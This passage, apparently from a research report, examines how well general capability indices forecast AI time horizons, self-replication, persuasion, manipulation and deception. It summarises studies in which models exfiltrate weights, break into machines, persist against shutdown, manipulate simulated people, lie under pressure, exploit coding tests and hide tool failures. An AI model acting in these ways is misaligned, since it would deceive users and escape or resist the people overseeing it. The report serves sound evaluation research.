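The straight line is also an assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains and look equal on a logarithmic scale.

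### Forecasts and measurements

In February 2026, one forecaster tried to estimate the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR did. The forecaster added scores from four newer benchmarks to the ECI, recalculated it and fitted it to the horizons of eight recent models. Opus 4.6 came out far ahead, largely because of its very high score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including an even higher one on ARC-AGI-2. Adding this one model made the puzzles look easier, and GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6.

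METR measured 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.8 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, so the extra data had reversed a ranking that matched METR's. METR's intervals for the two models overlap, however, so its ranking is also uncertain. The forecast changed even though neither model had changed or taken a new test, because with so few scores per model it depended on the index's difficulty estimate for a single benchmark.

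Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, and published the results as a chart. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Alexander Barry, a statistician who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, read the values off the chart and fitted them to METR's time horizons, with an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon. He predicted 50% horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that METR's tasks were too short to confirm the second figure. He put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 5.5 hours, which would be easier to check.

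| Source of figure for Mythos Preview | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Barry, first forecast | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Barry, revised forecast | 33.8 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Donahue | about 16 hours | 2.7 hours |
| METR's measurement of an early version | at least 16 hours | 3.1 hours |

METR's interval for the 50% horizon was 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and that interval doesn't rule out any of the forecasts. Barry's first forecast for the 80% horizon was 77% too high. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, he points out that METR tested a version of the model from February or March, whereas Anthropic's index value was for the version announced in April. The April version was much better at hacking, so it may have been better at other software work too. The same mismatch makes Donahue's success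 less impressive, because he also used scores from the April version.

Barry's revised forecasts are lower because Anthropic recalculated its index with 11 evaluations instead of 25. The change reduced his forecast for Mythos Preview by 16% and his forecast for Opus 4.7 by 18%, to 15.4 hours. He also predicted 20.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.8. In September 2026, METR's page still listed Opus 4.7 among the models without a time horizon, so there was no measurement to compare with his forecast for that model.

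### Why a fit above 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks

When a company releases a series of models, each usually better than the last, almost anything that rises over time will correlate with their time horizons. For the eight Claude models in Donahue's table, from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, a linear fit on release date alone predicts the logarithm of the 50% time horizon with an R² of 0.98.

Extending that line to April 2026 gives about 14 hours for Mythos Preview, compared with Barry's 40. Release date and Anthropic's index fit the older models almost equally well, but their forecasts for the next one differ by a factor of three, so the fit to past models is little help in choosing between the forecasts. A better test is whether the index explains why a model did better or worse than others released at the same time.

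Donahue's data allow a small version of this test. Among his 14 recent models, release date alone predicts horizon with an R² of 0.94, and the index predicts it with an R² of 0.977. The partial correlation between index and horizon, controlling for release date, is about 0.8, so the index contains information about horizon that release date does not. But with only 14 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the models come from the same developer.

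The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. Donahue fitted six kinds of curve to all 19 models, and each curve had an R² above 0.9. Their forecasts for Mythos Preview ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. The lowest came from the curve with the best fit, which bent downwards beyond the last data point.

Forecasts based on time alone can also fail badly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra extrapolated METR's trend and guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. By November, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), METR had added longer tasks and found that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish ones that take a person about a working week. The horizon was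 doubling every 3.6 months.

An accurate forecast of METR's horizon may still poorly predict how long a model can work unaided in a real organisation. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons predicted from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google published for their own internal work. The predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap comes from extrapolating the index beyond the horizons METR has measured. But METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

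### What self-replication involves

Autonomous replication means that a model, without human help, gets a copy of itself running on another computer and keeps it running. The model first needs computing power, which it could buy with money it has obtained or take by breaking into someone's machine. It also needs a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces. It must then install the weights with the software that runs them and lets the model act, and keep the copy running if the machine's owner or the model's developer tries to shut it down.

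AISI built RepliBench (2025) to test these abilities one at a time, and never asked a model to carry out the whole sequence. Its 20 families of tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, installing a model on new computers, and persisting there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than 50% of the time on 15 of the 20 families, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

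The success rate also overstates how often a model succeeds on a single attempt, because AISI counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 6.7% chance of success on each one has a 50% chance of solving the task. Ten attempts are realistic for some steps, such as installing software on a rented computer, but less realistic for stealing weights from a guarded server, where the first failure might alert the developer.

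Other researchers have tested all or most of the sequence. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the model had to transfer its code and weights to a machine it could already access and produce a copy with the same abilities. This is harder than installing a different model, which earlier tests by OpenAI and Google required, because a full copy could replicate again.

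*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, dropped the assumption that the model already has access to the target machine. The model had to break in, copy its weights and tools there, and get the copy running. The researchers also tested chains, in which the copy repeats the process against a new target. They describe their work as the first to combine hacking with full replication. However, the model did not have to earn money, and an outsider trying to copy a leading closed model would also have to get its weights off the developer's servers.

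The newest results cover a narrower skill in more models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) tested whether models could write a program that replicates itself, and counted a success only if a copy of the copy also worked. Five frontier models succeeded, as did two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Several others of similar size failed. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that the researchers ran on their own computers succeeded.

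These results fit a general index reasonably well, since the more capable models succeeded and the weaker ones failed. But models with similar parameter counts got different results, so size alone would not have predicted which models succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 failed only because the provider's content filter blocked the request. The researchers had shown separately that it could write such a program. A forecaster who treated the blocked request as a lack of ability would have grouped one of the strongest models with the weakest.

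### The arithmetic of chained steps

Suppose replication takes five steps, and success at each step is independent of the others. The chance of completing all five is then the product of their individual chances. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 3%. At 90% per step it is 59%, and at 95% it is 77%.

As in the earlier example of a ten-step attack, steady improvement on individual steps can produce a sudden change in success on the whole task. The table assumes that all steps are equally difficult and that a model's success at each one follows the ECI's S-shaped curve with a slope of 0.1.

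| Model's capability compared with the steps' difficulty | One step | Five steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50.0% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 10 points higher | 73.1% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 20 points higher | 88.1% | 53% | 8% |
| 30 points higher | 95.3% | 78% | 38% |
| 40 points higher | 98.2% | 91% | 70% |

At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, each row is about eight and a half months after the one above it. An evaluator who ran only the twenty-step test would see a success rate of 8% or less for the first 17 months, even as success at the individual steps rose from 50% to 88%. Over the next 17 months, the twenty-step success rate would jump from 8% to 70%, while success at the individual steps improved by only ten percentage points.

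The average of the component scores can be misleading. If four steps of a task succeed 95% of the time and the fifth only 10%, the average is 78%, but the whole task succeeds just 8% of the time. Five steps at 78% each have the same average, but the task succeeds 29% of the time. Perfecting the four easy steps in the first case would raise the task's success rate only from 8% to 10%, and if the fifth step were impossible, the task would always fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing whether a model could replicate while avoiding the other five.

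#### When steps are not independent

The five steps may not succeed or fail independently. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all five could succeed together in anywhere from 50% of attempts, if no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, to 90%, if they always fail together. Assuming independence gives 59%, which is near the bottom of that range.

METR's results suggest that failures cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, so that its overall success rate is 50%. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would almost guarantee at least one success on any task. With GPT-5's pattern, ten attempts would produce a success on only about 67% of tasks,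 because the model would keep failing at the remaining third.

The shape of METR's curves also suggests that a task's length, or its number of steps, doesn't determine how likely a model is to fail. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal mistake, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it is a tenth (70 minutes compared with 12 hours), so some short tasks must be unexpectedly hard for the model and some long ones unexpectedly easy.

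In a real attempt at replication, each step would also affect the next. A clumsy break-in might set off an alarm and make persisting harder, which would lower the chance of success below the product of the separate scores. Separate tests also start each step from a clean state that the evaluators prepared, whereas a model in a real attempt has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. But an agent that notices a failure can try another route, such as renting a computer when it can't break into one, which would raise its chances.

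### Component scores or a general index

No published study appears to have compared a general index with scores on individual steps as predictors of replication. Such a study would need to score the same models on a general index, on every step and on the whole sequence, then check its forecasts on models left out of the fit. RepliBench tested the steps separately, without testing the whole sequence. The replication tests of 2025 and 2026 covered much of the sequence, but they did not check whether RepliBench scores or the ECI would have predicted the results.

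For a model that already exists, component scores should be a better guide than a general index, provided the forecaster looks at the weakest necessary step instead of the average. A general index works much like an average, so it can't identify that step and would miss a developer's sudden progress on it. If hacking were the weak step, with a 50% chance of success, and the other four steps each had a 95% chance, the chance of complete success would be 41%. A jump in hacking ability like that of Mythos Preview, about 8 points on a slope of 0.1, would raise it to 56% with no change in general capability.

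The index is more useful than component scores for forecasting models that don't exist yet, because forecasters have a long record of how the index rises and only one or two rounds of the component scores. Its success in predicting time horizons is some reason to expect it to predict how well models will perform the software steps in replication. There is less reason to expect this for steps such as obtaining money or evading a shutdown, because few of its benchmarks resemble them.

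Long chains of steps limit both methods because success depends on very high reliability at each step. To complete twenty independent steps 90% of the time, a model must succeed at each one 99.5% of the time. METR (2026) estimates that measuring even a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them, whereas its whole set had 228 tasks.

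## Persuasion and manipulation

A chatbot can change people's minds by giving them good reasons or by tricking them, and the two need separate forecasts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as offering facts, reasons and evidence that people can weigh for themselves. Manipulation bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

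A forecaster also has to separate a model's ability to persuade (capability) from its willingness to do so (propensity). Most persuasion tests instruct a model to persuade someone and score the result, so a model that declines gets the same low score as one that tries and fails.

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About two-thirds of them discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, and the rest read information cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In some conversations they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the others they told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was told to use them and 8.8% when it was told not to deceive.

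Yet both versions changed people's views on policy about equally often. The manipulative prompt did better on one measure in finance and on some in health, but conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less persuasive. Counting a model's attempts at manipulation is therefore a poor way to predict how well they work. Results in one field were also a poor predictor of results in another, since the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But the study covered only one model, so it can't show whether the models that manipulate most often are also the most effective at it.

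### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. No people took part. When a test needed a listener or a judge, GPT-4.1 mini played the listener and GPT-4o the judge.

The researchers also measured each model's general capability by averaging its standardised scores on MMLU-Pro and an instruction-following test. They correlated this average with each persuasion score, much as Ren and colleagues had done for safety benchmarks. The table covers the eight tests that gave consistent results.

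| Test | What the model has to do | Type | Rank correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
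| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a secret word without noticing | Manipulative | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into something harmless | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and get the listener to hand over money | Manipulative | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the listener of a false answer to a factual question | Manipulative | −0.57 |

In the ninth test, a model argued for a wrong answer in a debate with two other AI agents. The test's reliability was 0.74, below the researchers' threshold of 0.80, partly because they had capped the length of each message.

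The eight reliable tests ranked the models quite differently, with a mean rank correlation of 0.25 between pairs of tests. Across all nine tests, seven models came first on at least one. Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Correcting for noise raised the mean correlation only to 0.29, so noise explains little of the disagreement.

The rational tests had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, compared with 0.03 among the manipulative tests and 0.06 between the two groups. But general capability accounts for much of the agreement between the rational tests. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlated at 0.56, and their correlations with general capability, 0.90 and 0.63, would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.57 (0.90 × 0.63). After the researchers controlled for capability, the correlation between the two tests was −0.01. A forecaster who already knew a model's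 general capability would learn almost nothing about one of these scores from the other.

Most of the remaining agreement came from small models, which ranked near the bottom on most tests. The mean correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Range restriction could explain part of this drop, but frontier models also differ in which tasks they refuse.

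#### How refusals produce a negative correlation

More capable models scored worse on False Claim because they declined the task more often. Each model was asked to write eleven paragraphs for each of 120 questions, using a different persuasion strategy each time. Some models refused outright, and others wrote a paragraph that corrected the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. Counting both refusals and corrections, the rate of declining ranged from 12% for EXAONE 4.0.1 32B to 84% for Fable 5.1.

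A model's score is roughly the share of paragraphs in which it argues for the false claim, multiplied by how often those paragraphs convince the listener. Sol argued for the claim about 36% of the time and succeeded in 91% of those attempts, so it scored about 0.36 × 0.91 = 33%. A model with the median success rate of 63% that argued for the claim 88% of the time would score about 0.88 × 0.63 = 55%, well above Sol, despite being much less convincing.

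The correlations fit this explanation. The share of paragraphs that a model declined correlated at 0.76 with its general capability and at −0.81 with its score. If capability affected the score only through declining, capability and score would correlate at about −0.62 (0.76 × −0.81), close to the observed −0.57.

When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that argued for the false claim, the models that most often declined to do so were the most persuasive. False Claim's mean correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. This method may overstate how persuasive those models are, because they in effect choose which claims to argue for. If Sol corrected the least plausible claims and argued for the rest, it would have a high success rate without being unusually persuasive. A fairer comparison would use only claims that all the models argued for.

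Refusals affected the other tests too. Excluding direct refusals and empty responses raised the mean correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34, mostly because of a few extreme cases. Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every round of MakeMePay. Even with Fable 5.1 counted as scoring zero, MakeMeSay scores correlated with capability at 0.58, so capability seems to help with manipulation when models don't refuse.

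#### How far the results can be trusted

With fifteen models, a single rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27. The 95% interval for the mean correlation of 0.25 runs from 0.00 to 0.50, and the true correlation for False Claim, measured at −0.57, could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to −0.1. The split between rational and manipulative tests is also tentative. The researchers grouped the tests in eighteen ways, and this split was not significant after they corrected for the number of groupings (p = 0.39).

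Using GPT-4.1 mini as the simulated listener is a bigger problem for forecasting effects on people. The model might be persuaded by arguments that people would reject, or be persuaded so easily that strong persuaders get similar scores. The researchers repeated parts of two tests with a Claude model as the listener, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. The results therefore don't depend entirely on one AI listener, though people could still respond differently from both models.

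### Whether models have a stable propensity to manipulate

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested how much six models manipulate in six simulated situations. The models bargained over tokens, argued the false side of a debate, shared a common fund, sold products with defects, sat on a selection committee while secretly favouring one candidate, and sorted a user's email under hidden pressure to bury messages on a certain topic. Across 13,590 runs, the researchers varied the instructions (from forbidding manipulation to allowing it), the rewards, and how hard it was to succeed honestly.

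Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much they manipulated when manipulation was allowed. Across the ten pairs of the first five situations, the mean rank correlation was 0.055, and four of the ten correlations were negative. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least when selling products. The researchers conclude that models have no stable propensity to manipulate.

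Six models are too few to support such a strong conclusion. With only six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none of the ten correlations exceeded 0.60 in either direction. Averaging them helps, but they all come from the same six models. The scores for the five situations also measured different things. The bargaining score was how often a model lied about its valuation, while the debate score was how often it shifted the beliefs of a simulated jury, which depends on ability as well as willingness. Those scores could be unrelated even if each reflected a stable trait.

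Some narrower patterns did carry over from one situation to another. Llama 3.3 70B often ignored prohibitions. When the instructions forbade manipulation, it still withheld 42% of its tokens from the common fund and buried emails about 20% of the time, compared with less than 6% for every other model. Claude Opus 4.7 responded less than the other reasoning models to changes in instructions and rewards when bargaining, and it almost never buried an email even when allowed to. A single "manipulativeness" score would probably predict little, but a model's tendency to obey a prohibition might be stable enough to use in forecasts. Anyone matching these results to capability scores would need to check which models were tested, because the paper's list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 where the text has GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

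The situation better predicted when manipulation would increase. Task difficulty mattered most when models could gain by misrepresenting facts, while instructions and rewards mattered most when they could gain by misrepresenting their intentions or acting covertly. The researchers had noticed this pattern in the first five situations and predicted, before running the email task, that instructions would matter more there than difficulty. Instructions mattered six times as much. One successful prediction is limited evidence, but it suggests asking how a company will instruct a model as well as which model it will use.

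### Experiments with people

#### Scale and post-training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether larger models are more persuasive. Its three experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, most of whom discussed a political issue with a model trying to change their mind. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

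Post-training turns a model that only predicts text into a usable assistant. The researchers gave one group of open models identical post-training, so the models differed mainly in scale, measured by the computation used for their initial training. In this group, each tenfold increase in computation made models 1.83 points more persuasive (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models whose developers had done their own post-training, the increase was 0.32 points (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85). Scale may still matter for those models, but differences in post-training obscured any effect.

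Those differences can be large. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two versions were the same size. Among the models with identical post-training, a gain that large would take nearly a hundred times as much computation.

Even a small model can become much more persuasive without any change in its general capability. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least twelve candidate replies from Llama 3.1 8B. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Llama itself was unchanged, so its scores on ordinary benchmarks would not have shown the increase.

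The more persuasive models and prompts tended to produce more checkable claims per conversation, and those claims were less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer version of GPT-4o than for the older one. A conversation full of apparent evidence can therefore look like rational persuasion while misleading the listener.

#### Rankings when models comply

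Model rankings can be fairly stable when the task stays similar and almost no model refuses. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased support for the position it argued for by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The order was the same on both issues, but only the gap between Claude and Grok was large compared with the uncertainty.

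However, the prompt could change how the models ranked. GPT-5's effect was 20.4 points when the researchers simply asked it to persuade, but 11.0 when they told it to rely on facts and evidence. Claude's effect was 17.4 with the plain prompt and 20.3 with the facts prompt. GPT-5 was therefore the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the facts prompt.

#### Willingness to mislead

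In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version with its safeguards removed raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the standard version raised it by 11.9 points. Both versions tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Telling the standard version to use only accurate arguments cut the effect to about 4.6 points.

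GPT-5.2, a newer and more powerful model, almost always refused to promote the theories. A forecaster who extrapolated from GPT-4o using general capability would have expected an effect at least as large. The refusals don't show how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be without its safeguards.

#### Comparisons with human experts

By 2026, AI was better than expert humans at persuading strangers by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI and humans tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with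 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage depended on how much it could write. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters they had coached, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variance in persuasiveness. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

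The number of claims could help predict persuasiveness without a new experiment on people, because software can count them. But Chen and colleagues analysed 4,790 conversations and found almost no relationship between a model's use of sources, evidence and numbers and how far people changed their minds. They rated each conversation from 1 to 5 instead of counting claims, and compared individual conversations instead of group averages, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Researchers would need to test whether claim counts predict the persuasiveness of models that were not used to find the pattern.

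### Choosing a predictor

General capability is a sensible starting point for forecasting how well a model makes reasoned arguments, especially when the models range from weak to strong. It is much less useful for comparing frontier models, where differences in post-training and prompting can outweigh a large difference in scale. For these models, a forecaster should ask whether the developer trained each one to persuade, and test each with more than one prompt.

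For manipulation, the forecaster needs to estimate separately how often the model will attempt it and how often its attempts will succeed. Refusal rates on similar tasks and details of the model's safety training are the best guide to the attempt rate. Capability is some guide to the success rate, but testing a version without safeguards would be better, because a low score from the released model may reflect only its refusals. If users can remove the safeguards, as they often can with open-weight models, the success rate matters more than the released version's refusal rate.

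## Deception

Someone forecasting deception has to choose which of three things to predict. The first is skill, or how well a model can make people believe something false when it tries. The second is how often it deceives under pressure or for a reward, for instance when an operator's instructions make the truth inconvenient. The third is how often it deceives when nobody has asked it to and it has no obvious reason to.

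General capability should make a model more skilled at deception. Keeping a false story consistent, remembering what each listener knows and guessing what they will check all take reasoning and memory. But capability doesn't determine whether a model tends to deceive, because a developer can train a very capable model to be honest, or a weak one to tell users whatever they want to hear.

A more capable agent can deceive users less often even if it hides a larger share of its failures, because it fails less often. Suppose a weak coding agent fails at 30% of its tasks and hides 20% of those failures. Its users would get a false report on 6% of tasks. If a stronger agent fails at only 5% of tasks but hides 60% of its failures, its users would get a false report on 3%.

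Whether a user requested the lie also matters for forecasting. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on frontier models from six developers and distinguished harmful compliance, in which a model follows a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues motives of its own. Refusal rates should help predict lies that a user requests, as they did for manipulation, but they are a weaker guide to unrequested ones.

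### Lying under pressure

*Safetywashing* found that TruthfulQA, often used as an honesty test, mostly tracks capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model believes from what it says.

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples centres on a simple proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. To establish what a model believes, the researchers asked it the question neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, added two indirect questions. If the answers conflicted, they recorded that the model had no belief. Separately, they gave the model a prompt that made the truth inconvenient, such as a request for a speech by a politician who wants to boast that poverty has almost disappeared.

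Another AI model then labelled each answer by what it implied about the proposition. A statement that contradicted the tested model's own belief counted as a lie. A belief that contradicted the facts counted as an inaccuracy, so a model could be wrong without lying. The automatic labels matched the researchers' own in 86.4% of 150 sampled examples.

Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computation used for training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty, measured as the share of examples without a lie, tended to fall (−0.60).

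Part of this fall comes from the scoring, because a model counts as lying only when it contradicts a belief it holds. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, lied on 13% of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 27%. But Llama gave a clear, honest answer on only 14%, compared with Claude's 48%. On the rest, the models were evasive or had no consistent belief. When they had a consistent belief and made a clear statement, Llama lied 49% of the time and Claude 36%.

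The same correction doesn't remove the trend among the Qwen 2.5 models. Lies rose from 15% of all examples for the smallest model to 49% for the largest, and from 49% to 68% of the clear statements. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation with computation weakened but remained. It disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts.

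The prompts may have contributed too. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, which describes the benchmark and ranks newer models on it, contributors wrote the prompts to defeat seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those seven may look less honest than other models because the prompts targeted them.

#### Newer scores

The best models on the leaderboard now score about 96%. The scores come from 500 examples that the researchers have kept private.

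| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 87.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3% |
| o1 | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 44.5% |

Capability alone has not reliably predicted how often models lie. Extending the 2025 trend, in which more capable models lied more, would have produced badly wrong forecasts for the Claude models. Assuming that more capable models lie less would also have failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more capable than Claude 3 Opus, which is a year older, but scored 23 points lower on honesty. Gemini 3 Flash later scored about 48% on the public examples, roughly the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash had on the private ones.

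Extra reasoning has no consistent effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored ten points higher with thinking switched on, while o3-mini scored 49.7% at low effort and 46.8% at high effort, a difference within the margin of error.

Scale Labs counts evasive answers and missing beliefs as not lying. These make up about 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model, so a score of 96% does not mean that a model told the truth 96% of the time.

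Honesty can also change while capability stays the same. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful, Llama 2 7B's honesty score rose by about 12 points.

### Deception at work

MASK tests single answers, while *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use tools, write code and work through long assignments. Its tasks are set in 28 professional settings, from clinical trials to financial compliance. In the tool tasks, a tool might return an explicit error, and the agent has to report what happened. In the coding tasks, the agent can exploit the tests instead of solving the problem. In the long tasks, new facts arrive partway through, and the agent has to correct its earlier records.

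The researchers wrote each of the 1,532 tasks in two versions. The neutral version contained only routine instructions. The induced version added pressure (such as a threat to replace the agent), an incentive, an opportunity to escape checks, or a conflict between goals. Everything else stayed the same, so the difference in results measures the inducement's effect on the model. The neutral version comes closer to testing unprompted deception, though a failed tool already gives the model a reason to lie.

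An AI judge labelled the results, and its labels matched the human reviewers' combined verdict in 97 of 100 sampled cases. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each model deceived, first in the neutral version and then in the induced version.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 → 37 | 2 → 32 | 2 → 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 → 46 | 11 → 27 | 6 → 85 |
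| Claude Opus 5 | 9 → 36 | 20 → 64 | 58 → 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 → 36 | 22 → 68 | 53 → 79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 → 67 | 13 → 28 | 55 → 97 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 → 81 | 4 → 22 | 22 → 99 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19 → 78 | 7 → 44 | 51 → 99 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 → 55 | 5 → 40 | 3 → 100 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 → 27 | 2 → 11 | 33 → 94 |

A low neutral rate of deception does not reliably indicate a low induced rate. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest neutral rate but the highest induced rate. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between neutral and induced rates is 0.48 for tool use, 0.63 for coding and −0.10 for long tasks. With so few models, none of these correlations is statistically significant.

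Results on one kind of task don't reliably predict results on another. The induced rates for tool use and long tasks correlate at 0.67, but the rates for coding correlate at −0.13 with tool use and −0.30 with long tasks. This may be because exploiting a test and misreporting a failed download are different behaviours, even if both count as deception.

#### The relation with capability

Xu and colleagues compared each model's induced rate with its score on the most similar public benchmark they could find. In tool use, models that scored higher on τ³-Banking, a test of customer-service agents, generally deceived less, but in coding, deception tended to rise slightly with scores on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. On long tasks, so many rates were close to 100% that any effect of capability would have been hard to see.

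A single coefficient for capability would therefore be wrong for at least one of these tasks. Nine models from five developers are too few to estimate three separate coefficients with any confidence, and the slight trend in coding could easily be due to chance.

The differences between developers are larger. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had coding scores similar to those of the two GPT models, but deceived in about two-thirds of induced coding tasks, compared with about 30% for the GPT models. On long tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar capability scores, but their induced deception rates were 94% and 48%. Claude's high deception rates on coding tasks are also surprising because earlier Claude models did well on MASK, so a developer's good results on one honesty test are not enough to predict its results on another.

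AISI looked for models that cheated unprompted by searching the internet for a solution, attacking systems outside the task or probing the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not attempt this more often, and AISI thinks the behaviour depends largely on the details of each developer's training, including alignment training. Cheating is deception only if the model also hides it, but the result is a reason not to forecast misconduct from capability alone.

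### Does dishonesty make a better deceiver?

An honesty score might predict deceptive skill if models that lie readily are also good at it. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of the party game Among Us built inside Minecraft. Two of the eight players are secretly imposters, who try to kill the others without being caught. The six crewmates complete missions and vote to eject anyone they suspect. Twelve models played 1,152 matches, with every model facing every other in both roles.

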